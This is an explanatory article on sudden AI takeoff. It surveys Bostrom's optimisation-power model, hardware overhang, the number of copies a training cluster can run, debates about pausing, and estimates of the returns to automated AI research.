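# Sudden AI takeoff: hardware and algorithms compared with organisations and human-AI teams

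## What a sudden takeoff is and what might drive one

An AI takeoff is the transition from general AI, which can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, to superintelligence, which greatly exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Some authors set the bar for superintelligence at exceeding large organisations of people. A takeoff is sudden if it lasts months or less. Much of this vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book's fourth chapter, Bostrom sorted takeoffs into fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). "Sudden" therefore covers his fast takeoffs and the quickest of his moderate ones.

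Authors also disagree about when a takeoff starts, which affects how long it seems to last. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count AI as general once it can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. For desk work, at least, that is a lower bar than doing nearly all intellectual work. If machines clear the lower bar five years before the higher one and become superintelligent soon after clearing the higher one, an author who counts from the lower bar will call the takeoff gradual, while one who counts from the higher bar will call it sudden.

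Writers on the subject often confuse whether general AI will appear abruptly, after years in which machines fell well short of it, with whether ability will climb abruptly once general AI exists. Either can happen without the other. General AI could arrive abruptly and be followed by a slow takeoff. Suppose a laboratory finds a missing method, and within a month its systems go from failing at most office work to doing nearly all of it. Further gains then depend on new chip factories and long experiments, so thirty years pass before any machine is far ahead of people. A sudden takeoff could also follow a gradual arrival. Suppose machines master one profession after another over twenty years, AI research last, and superintelligence follows six months later.

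An essay from the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, describes two ways "real" AI might arrive. It might come slowly, at the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power for a given price. Or someone might discover a "secret sauce" when the processing power to run a human-like mind is already cheap and plentiful. Bostrom's timescales of minutes, months and decades cover only what happens after AI arrives. But the way it arrives could affect how fast it then improves, because a late discovery on cheap hardware would let its owners run many copies at once, and those copies could help make the AI more capable.

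### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom expressed the speed of the climb as a fraction:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is a system's intelligence and dI/dt is the rate at which it changes. O is optimisation power, the effort that anyone, including the system itself, puts into making the system more intelligent. R is recalcitrance, Bostrom's word for how strongly the system resists that effort. As *Superintelligence 6* notes, the equation is true by definition, so nobody can refute it or use it to predict a date. It is useful for sorting arguments, because any reason to expect a sudden takeoff has to be a reason to expect a large O or a small R. The information scientist Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, complained that Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from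 advanced AI, answers this kind of worry by treating intelligence as a single number only in a toy model.

The case that gives the argument its force is one in which the system supplies part of its own optimisation power. Benthall, adapting a linear model of Bostrom's, wrote O = αI + β. The term αI is the system's contribution, which grows with its intelligence, and β is the steady contribution of outsiders such as a team of researchers. If recalcitrance stays at a constant k, then

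dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

and the solution, starting from intelligence I₀, is

I(t) = (I₀ + β/α) · e^(αt/k) − β/α

This is exponential growth. With α at zero, the same outside effort would raise intelligence only in a straight line.

Exponential growth can be slow. In an invented example, human level is 1, time is measured in years, and recalcitrance, k, is 1. At the start people do nine tenths of the work and the system one tenth, so β is 0.9 and α is 0.1. Intelligence then passes 9 after about six years and 100 after about twenty-four. If recalcitrance were a hundred times lower, intelligence would reach 100 in a little under three months, though the curve would have the same shape. The ratio k/α sets the pace, and a recalcitrance that rises with intelligence can flatten the curve altogether.

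At the level of 9 in this example, the system's own effort equals that of the outsiders. Bostrom called this point the crossover. Beyond it, the system's own actions drive most of its improvement. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far an ordinary project can be from it. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend half a per cent of their working hours searching. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, and their next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback is real but very weak. If Google's services also drove its employees around, planned their meals and organised their thoughts, Google might gain nearly 10 per cent from a comparable improvement across all those services, and the feedback would begin to matter.

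The guide's author does not find Bostrom's case convincing, and considers its most controversial step to be the claim that human-level AI would either improve explosively before the crossover or already be close to it. Such a project would surely attract more money and attention, but a comment beneath the guide points out that effort on all sorts of projects rises all the time without any of them coming to supply nearly as much of its own inputs as the rest of the world does.

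### Compute and algorithms

Compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run AI, is one ingredient of progress that developers can buy outright. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers from data, and running the model means using those numbers to do work. A developer pays for training once per model and for running every time someone uses it.

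Better methods can substitute for more hardware. A method's algorithmic efficiency is higher the less compute it needs to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in the base year. Two years later it trains a successor with four times as much physical compute, using methods that need only a third of the compute to reach any given performance. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12, to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in base-year terms. The successor is about as good as a model trained by the old methods with twelve times the original compute, which does not mean it is twelve times as intelligent.

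The same laboratory also illustrates why the compute used to train a model should be counted separately from the compute used to run it. If the original run took 100 days, the laboratory's machines deliver about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. If one copy of the model needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to work at a human pace, those machines can run more than eleven thousand copies at once when training ends. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1985) observed that a very intelligent machine would cost a great deal to train but the next one would cost very little, because its owners could transfer the contents of the first machine's memory to it.

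Hardware may have low recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for resistance to improvement, because a project with money can grow by orders of magnitude by buying more of it. Faster chips would also make an AI more capable even if its software stayed the same. Bostrom (1998) reasoned in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that if processor speed doubled every eighteen months, a human-level AI would think twice as fast after the first upgrade. At that rate a thousandfold speed-up would take fifteen years, so the chip trend alone would produce a takeoff, but not a sudden one.

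### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, the guide to the third chapter of Bostrom's book, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, for example a thousand times faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and it becomes more capable by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people can do work that other animals cannot.

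The forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of searching for a single fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one would. A group does much better on work that splits into independent pieces. Bostrom held that each form could eventually build the others, so all three could accomplish the same things in the long run.

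In this debate, an organisation is a coordinated group of people, such as a company, ministry or research laboratory, together with the computers and software it uses. The definition includes the machines because better software can let a firm do more even if none of its staff has learned anything. Organisations most resemble the collective form of superintelligence, but Bostrom does not count them as superintelligences. In 1998 he excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one human brain, such as holding a real-time conversation. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, his 2014 book reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any present human group.

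AISafety.info says that a corporation can do things far beyond any individual, such as designing every part of a smartphone or selling coffee in thousands of places at once. But it argues that no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to match Einstein in inventing general relativity. The claim about the physicists is a guess that nobody can test. The point about speed is harder to dispute, and *Superintelligence 5* adds that companies, governments and academic fields are slower than their individual members. When someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee reacts in seconds, but the company took months or years to set up its procedures and incentives for dealing with theft.

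Solomonoff thought communication limits what groups of scientists can achieve, because they exchange ideas through speech and writing, which have very small capacity. The parts of one large machine could share information quickly and in full detail. He therefore concluded that increasing a machine's capacity would increase its scientific output by a much larger factor. If he was right, a society of AI systems could work together far better than a human firm with as many members, and estimates of its abilities based on the record of human firms would be too low.

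### How the dispute arose

The central idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. His better-known 1965 version defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later used this version as the starting point for a study of reinvestment in intelligence. Good's argument includes no estimate of how long the explosion would take.

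Solomonoff made one in 1985, and built it on falling hardware costs. Let c be the size of the computer-science community, counting its machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both equal to 1 at the start. His two equations were

dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here R is yearly spending on AI researchers. An R of 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at starting prices. With the constant A at about 0.173, computing power per dollar doubles every four years while the community stays at its original size. Spending adds machine researchers, who make computing cheaper, so the next dollar adds more of them. For any positive R, the community becomes infinite in a finite time, which is under five years if R is 1 and about eleven if R is 0.1. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that date, and claimed only a hundredfold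 growth. He also allowed about ten years before this for building ten thousand copies of the first human-level machine. He therefore forecast steep acceleration over about two decades rather than months.

The roboticist Hans Moravec used hardware to forecast when general AI would arrive. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls that his adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were powerful enough and that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs, whereas Moravec estimated in 1974 that the brain was about a million times more powerful than the computers AI researchers had. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster machines, and he expected cheap computers of sufficient power in the 2020s. In a debate with Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson objected that if the typical researcher's computer sets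 the pace, one could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing all the others (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* later used Moravec's figures to put the price of computing equivalent to a brain at about three dollars an hour. If those figures had been right and hardware had mattered much more than software, the robot revolution would already have begun.

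Bostrom's 2014 book combined these ideas and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. One reply to the explosion argument is that other things improve themselves too. Hanson asked why the argument does not apply to tools that people use to make better tools, and Benthall argued in 2012 that organisations already are self-improving intelligences. Bostrom judged that organisations have high recalcitrance, meaning that they are hard to improve, because people everywhere work at making them better and yet the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year.

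Four views have grown out of this exchange. The first is that computing will be so cheap by the time someone finds the right software (a hardware overhang) that many general AI systems could appear suddenly. The second, which is closest to Good's, is that AI systems that do AI research will improve their own software faster and faster, even if the hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed. This is called a software intelligence explosion. The third view focuses on organisations. It holds that firms and institutions already outperform any individual and already improve themselves, so AI will speed up an old process and may never break from it. The fourth is that the lead will pass to specialised systems, each built for a limited range of tasks, and to automated firms, whose workers and managers are all AI systems, rather than to a single general AI.

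## The view that cheap computing could make general AI arrive abruptly

The longer it takes to develop the software for general AI, the cheaper the computers that run it will be. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, therefore concluded that human-level AI would have fairly gradual effects if it arrived early and sharp effects if it arrived late. The "singularity" in the title is the explosive growth in machine intelligence that might follow human-level AI.

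### Early and late arrivals

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg began with a forecast that Moravec, Solomonoff and the writer Vernor Vinge had each made in some form. The forecast was that computers more powerful than the brain will be cheap within several decades, that cheap computers will lead to human-level software within about two decades more, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attack the second step, because people can have fast hardware and still not know how to program it. In a summary of his and Shulman's conference talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg reported that the link between hardware and AI performance was weak in many fields, though faster machines had clearly helped with chess, text processing and computer vision. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer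 science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much.

Sandberg suspected a serial bottleneck, meaning steps that people have to take one after another. Researchers need rare insights, and they cannot plan the next experiment until they have the results of the last one, so ten thousand people working for one year would probably not achieve more than a thousand people working for ten.

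If hardware limits AI progress, researchers have the software ready as soon as the largest machines can run it. The first human-level AI takes up nearly all the computing its owners can afford, so they cannot run a second copy. Further growth has to wait for more hardware and would start at about the pace of Moore's law. If software is the limit, hardware passes the level that a human-level AI needs and keeps improving for years while researchers look for the missing idea. When they find it, they can immediately run many copies, or fewer copies that are faster or larger, and set them to work on making better AI. Sandberg concluded that an optimist about software should expect an early and gradual singularity and a pessimist a late and sharp one, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth.

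If computing keeps getting cheaper, the longer the software for human-level AI takes to develop, the more copies a fixed budget can run once it exists. Suppose a project's budget is just enough to run one copy on today's hardware, and computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years. If the software takes ten years, the same budget will run 16 copies, and if it takes thirty years, 4,096. In general, the number is 2^(w/d), where w is the wait and d is the doubling time.

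AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as any situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does, and the hardware's owners can divert it to running them. If the software instead comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful AI is very expensive and such systems stay rare for a while.

Shulman and Sandberg's argument depends on the assumption that unfinished AI software could make little use of the growing stock of hardware. If researchers find the missing ideas one at a time, and each idea makes machines useful for another kind of work, businesses will fill the hardware with partly capable systems long before the last idea is found. General AI could then arrive gradually even if it arrives late. AI developers have not left hardware idle since 2010. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an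 estimate that the compute used to train large language models grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024.

The serial bottleneck is also a reason to doubt a sharp explosion, even though the argument for one relies on it. If ten thousand people cannot speed up a chain of insights and experiments, ten thousand copies of a human-level AI may not speed it up much either. Running the copies faster would help more than running more of them, but they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

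### How many copies a training cluster can run

The modern version of the argument does not depend on a long wait for software, because the computers used to train a model can run many copies of it afterwards.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let N be the number of its parameters, the internal numbers that training sets, and D the number of tokens in its training data. To produce one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOP. In training, the computer does the same calculation for each token of data and then works out how to adjust every parameter, which costs about twice as much again. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token and 6ND in all. If the cluster finishes in T seconds, it performs 6ND/T FLOP per second, and the number of tokens it can produce each second when it turns to running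 the model is

(6ND / T) / 2N = 3D / T

In the time it took to train the model, the cluster could generate three times as much text as the model was trained on, regardless of the model's size.

If, for illustration, the data (D) is 15 trillion tokens and training (T) takes 100 days, 3D/T is about 5 million tokens a second. If a worker needs 10 tokens a second, the cluster can run about 500,000 workers at once, day and night. A developer who trains on more data in the same time needs a larger cluster, which can then run more workers. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that the gap between the computing needed for training and for running a model widens as models grow. A model three times as large takes about nine times as much computing to train, because it also needs more data, but only three times as much to run. The commenter guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading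 model of 2023, had needed about 10,000 chips for training and perhaps eight to run.

The result depends on what counts as a worker. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, assumes that people think at 380 words a minute, which is about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or a little over 8 a second. But a model may need many more tokens than a person to do the same job. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that compares AI models with people on timed work, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At those rates, the illustrative cluster would support between 19,000 and 190,000 workers.

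Chips also tend to do less useful work per second when they run a model than when they train one. With long texts, for example, they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Denain and colleagues assumed that chips running models reach only 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed. If the illustrative cluster reached 40 per cent of peak speed when training a model and 10 per cent when running it, the number of workers would fall from 500,000 to about 130,000.

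Long reasoning can cut the number of AI workers much further. Since 2024 developers have improved models' answers by letting them write long chains of thought before they reply. Ord calculates that if a developer reaches a new level of ability by using a hundred times as much compute on each task, the new model can do only 1 per cent as many tasks on the day it is ready. That would leave the illustrative cluster with about 5,000 workers, or 500,000 working at a hundredth of the speed.

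Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success, has two opposing effects on how much work a developer's cluster can do after training. It increases the computing needed for training. If it takes as much computing as the original training and the developer fits both into the same 100 days, the cluster has to be twice as large, and it can later run twice as many copies of the model. But developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, which increases the computing needed for every task.

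The number of copies also doesn't measure how good each one is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that the owner of extra compute can run fewer but smarter models, or let each model think for longer, instead of running more copies. The best choice depends on the task. Half a million competent programmers could check a huge body of software in a day, but adding more copies will not solve a problem that needs an idea none of them would ever have. Copies of a single model are less likely to find such an idea than half a million different people, because the copies all have the same gaps in knowledge and ability.

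### Is there still an overhang?

Frontier developers no longer resemble Sandberg's imagined project, which finds the last missing idea while the world's computers are being used for other things. Denain and colleagues estimated that in autumn 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s (Nvidia chips used as a common unit of AI hardware), used 44 per cent of it to run models, and produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. They averaged over different ways of converting tokens into human work and got about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

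Fleets of this size make a sudden increase in the number of AI workers less likely. If OpenAI had stopped all its training and experiments and used every chip to run models, it would have had about 2.3 times as many digital workers. It could have bought or rented more chips, but it would have had to compete with other companies that wanted them for AI. Developers have already put to use most of the large reserve of idle hardware in Shulman and Sandberg's argument.

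The fleets do allow a sudden change in what the workers can do, because a developer can replace an old model with a new one on the same chips within days. A reader of AI Impacts observed that a single training run could therefore make a new ability available in many copies at once. If the new model can do 98 per cent of office work and the old one could do 95 per cent, few people will notice a break. But if the old one could do only 40 per cent, general AI will have arrived abruptly, with millions of workers on its first day. Cheap hardware helps an advance spread quickly but gives no reason to expect the advance to be large.

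The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner expects surplus computing to matter most inside AI laboratories. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he forecast that the computing fleets of 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred a leading laboratory employed in 2024. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of the rate in the illustrative calculation, and that the cost per token of running a model would stay roughly the same. He also acknowledged that a millionfold increase in researchers would not make research anywhere near a million times faster, because computing for experiments would be scarce.

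Ord thinks the first human-level systems may be scarce. If developers reach that level through long reasoning, each system may at first cost more to run than a person's wages. Researchers could then study such systems, and governments could see them demonstrated, before they had transformed anything. In 2025 there was little sign of such high costs for work that models could already do. Denain and colleagues estimated that an hour's debugging cost $50 to $100 from a software engineer and $1 to $10 from GPT-5. The first systems to reach a new level could still cost much more than that, but probably not for long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If that rate held for human-level work, a system that at first cost ten times a person's wages would cost the same as those wages after about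 eleven months.

### Would a pause build an overhang?

Governments could accidentally recreate the overhang if they halted AI development but let chip-making continue. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued this in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Most proposals for a pause restrict software but not hardware research, because chips have so many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power of graphics chips per dollar doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy at least 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately train much larger models, and the models' abilities might jump. Belrose thinks most of the danger comes from sudden jumps, since people would have little time to find and correct a new system's faults.

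Without a pause, developers would achieve the same 16-fold increase in less than two years at the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Ord cites, mainly by spending more. A ten-year pause would therefore leave a large overhang only if developers could also make up the lost growth in spending. Others expect chips to improve much faster. A comment on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical three-year pause with three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, after which a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing. On Belrose's trend, it would buy about 2.3 times as much after three years.

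In *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argued that a surplus of chips would lead to rapid progress after a pause in AI development only if two conditions were met. The pause would have to end suddenly or developers would have to evade it, and AI would have to be able to catch up with where it would have been without the pause. He doubted that it could catch up completely. Developers learn from each large training run how to do the next, so a laboratory that skipped several sizes would probably waste some of its compute. A pause would also reduce the revenue, investment and talented staff that AI products attract. Even a partial catch-up might be bad if it hurried developers through the last stages before very dangerous models, when time for safety research is most valuable.

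Many people who cite the overhang as an objection to a pause do not say whether they think a pause would do more harm than good or only less good than it seems. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* separates these two claims. If catch-up growth after a five-year pause wins back two years, general AI still arrives three years later than it would have. A critic who calls the pause harmful has to argue that those three extra years of preparation are worth less than the steadier progress they replaced.

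The danger in a treaty between rival countries begins before the pause ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop advancing, but their stocks of computing double every six months. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years of pause it would need less than six, because it would have much more computing. As the pause continues, the leader has less time to detect cheating and respond, so it has to pay for closer monitoring. In the paper's main example, both countries gain enough from the agreement to cover that cost only until month 19. If monitoring costs half as much, the limit moves to about month 32, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth making. Gan chose these inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the months are not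 forecasts.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts the risk in its own proposal for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of the proposal, calls the computing built during such a slowdown "dry tinder", because it would speed up the race if the deal collapsed. It argues for building it anyway, because inspectors can watch chips more easily than they can stop ideas from leaking, and developers with plenty of compute can use safer methods that need more of it. To guard against a collapse, the plan puts new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Each country could destroy its own machines as it withdrew, but could not easily defend them from the other.

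### Overhangs in other technologies

If pauses regularly led to sudden catch-up, the history of technology should contain examples. Jeffrey Heninger looked for them in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), going through several hundred graphs from a database of 135 cost and production histories and from 21 case studies of technological progress. He found no good example of a steady trend that stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, while an important input kept improving, and that then rose quickly back to its old line.

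The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Jet engines had appeared by then, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose very fast for two years, but it never quite reached the pre-war trend before stalling again. Few people spent much money on record-breaking cars, and Heninger suspected that someone would have fitted a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

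American Prohibition might also have produced an overhang, since industry in general improved greatly between 1920 and 1933, while brewing and distilling were illegal. Heninger could not find comparable prices, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. He later considered the United States navy between the world wars as a partial case. He explained in a comment on the LessWrong version of his post that it did not change his mind, because the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation and no other great power's navy showed the same pattern.

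Heninger tentatively suggested some reasons for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely and often replace it with new rules. Investors and students lose interest in a banned field. A ban can also slow the growth of computing itself, since AI developers buy a large share of the most advanced chips, and chip-makers would have less reason to improve them without those customers. In Gan's model, this slower growth would give the countries in a treaty more time.

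A reader of AI Impacts objected that a pause may affect AI differently from most technologies. Research on the technology itself is usually the bottleneck, and a ban stops that research. But if AI is limited by compute, compute will keep getting cheaper during a pause. The objection has some force, though it assumes that chips would improve nearly as fast with much less demand from AI.

Heninger's search is also more relevant to pauses than to Shulman and Sandberg's original argument, in which progress stops because the software is hard to write rather than because of a ban. He did find a similar case in optical cables, whose capacity grew steadily, stalled, and then rose rapidly to its old trend, because engineers had to make three separate changes work together before the next generation of cable was useful. He set this case aside because no policy had caused the delay. It is a modest precedent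 for a late and sudden arrival of AI, since capacity returned to its trend but did not exceed it.

### Racing to use up the hardware

In 2010, Sandberg asked how anyone could prevent general AI from arriving late and abruptly. He considered slowing Moore's law but doubted that anyone would want to. The other obvious option was to remove the software limits sooner. Some people who worried about AI later used this idea to argue that developers should advance AI as fast as they can. The smartest systems would then always need a large share of the world's computing, they argued, so no single discovery would make it possible to run thousands of them at once.

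Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suspect that intelligence has thresholds beyond which much more becomes possible. They argue that the step from apes to people was gradual by human standards but far too quick for other animals to adapt to. Similarly, an AI that filled a large part of the world's computers might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster minds could soon follow. They point out that a human uses about as much power as a large light bulb, while a modern data centre uses about as much as a small city. The comparison makes large gains in efficiency plausible, but it does not establish how quickly an AI could achieve them.

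Their other reply about hardware is harder to answer. If the hard part is training AI rather than running it, the hardware can run many fast copies once training ends. The 3D/T calculation gives the same result, which holds however hard developers race, as long as their methods need far more computing for training than for running. Racing can use up idle chips, but each large training run still frees hardware when it ends.

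Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that people would learn to make AI safe from a steady supply of ever smarter systems, since nobody knows how to give an AI the aims its makers want. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, and they note that he then set out to build far more computing hardware. His conduct weakens his case for moving quickly, though it does not refute the overhang argument itself. Developers can use up the world's spare hardware only if the supply does not grow even faster, and Altman was adding to it.

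## The view that AI research on AI could cause a sudden acceleration

Once a developer has trained an AI that can do AI research, the developer can run many copies of it on the chips used to train it. If the copies find better software, the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, which can improve the software again. If each round of improvement comes sooner than the last, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

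Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concentrate on software because a developer can put a better model to work almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Their co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They note that older technologies have also helped to improve themselves, since engineers use fast chips to design faster ones. AI may differ in how much of the work it would do itself. If it did all the work, every improvement in software would speed up all software research.

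### Davidson's compute-centred model

Much of this work builds on a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023 in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. That period ends roughly when general AI arrives, so its length measures how abrupt the arrival is, not how fast AI's abilities grow afterwards.

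Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all the tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI able to do a fifth of them, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In a rough calculation that assumed no help from AI, effective compute in the largest training run grew about threefold a year and took eight years to cross the gap. But AI able to do some of the tasks would speed up research on software and chips and attract more money. With these effects included, his best-guess inputs gave about five years. When he varied the inputs at random, the median was about three years, and a tenth of the simulations took less than ten months.

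He also guessed that superintelligence would follow general AI in less than a year, because software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year and general AI would multiply software research effort more than tenfold. All of this assumes that enough compute could have trained general AI with the methods of 2020, so it does not apply if general AI needs an idea that compute cannot replace. The model also leaves out training data and the delays between developing an AI and using it.

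### How much research each doubling takes

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what happens once AI can do every task in AI research, assuming hardware stays fixed from then on. They expect developers to be able to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers soon afterwards, though the first systems may need so much reasoning for each task that they get far less done. They think software efficiency doubles about every six months today, and roughly estimate that it might double every month or two once AI research is fully automated. Whether later doublings come faster or slower depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

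Their toy example begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, four researchers need four and a half months for the next eighteen, and progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers, two researchers write the next three in a month and a half, the doubling after that takes just over a month, and efficiency would become infinite eight months after the start. Research gets harder in both cases. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers also doubles each time.

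Eth and Davidson express this with a number, r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. To double software, researchers therefore have to multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. If researchers lose nothing by working in parallel, twice as many of them do that work in half the time, so the length of each doubling relative to the last is

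2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^−(1 − 1/r)

This is less than one whenever r is greater than one. In the toy example, r is about 0.63 in the slowing case and about 1.71 in the accelerating case. The table gives other values, with times in units of the first doubling.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 | no end |
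| 1 | 1 | 10 | no end |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first takes a month, all ten take a little over six months when r is 1.2 and about two years when r is 0.8. If the first takes six months, all ten take more than three years even when r is 1.2, which is too slow to count as sudden. The length of the first doubling therefore matters as much as whether r is above the threshold. Eth and Davidson make a similar point about an r of 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but if the first takes a month, software still improves about thirtyfold within a year.

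No real laboratory could complete an infinite series of doublings. There must be some best possible software for a fixed set of chips. As researchers approach that limit, r has to fall towards zero, because further research helps less and less, and once r is below one the doublings get longer. The formula also allows doublings to shrink to seconds, although experiments take time. Eth and Davidson see no good reason why the limit should lie just above human ability. Humans were merely the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science. Developers will also probably train the first automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs on its way to adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. How quickly r would fall as software approached the limit is unknown.

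### What the record of software research implies

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of algorithms of all kinds in which the median efficiency gain was 28 per cent a year. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of about 4, though they warn that this figure is very rough. For particular fields they use estimates from Epoch AI, with central values of 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for learning Atari-style games and similar tasks from less data, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve large logical puzzles. The uncertainty is wide even for image recognition, where the 5th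 to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4.

These figures cover only some kinds of progress. Developers also improve models after the main training and make them run faster, which Eth and Davidson believe might raise r by up to a factor of two. Software research also gives AI new abilities, which might raise r by another factor of two. They therefore estimate r at about 1 to 4 under past conditions.

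In the past, however, researchers had more computing power every year. With hardware fixed, they could not keep running larger experiments or find the easy improvements that appear whenever machines reach a new size. Whitfill and Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if researchers are a poor substitute for compute, a fixed stock of chips limits useful research effort. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs and that small experiments often predict the results of large ones, but they still lower their estimate to about 0.5 to 2. The size of this correction is a judgement, and the estimate, which was almost entirely above the threshold, now includes values on both sides of it.

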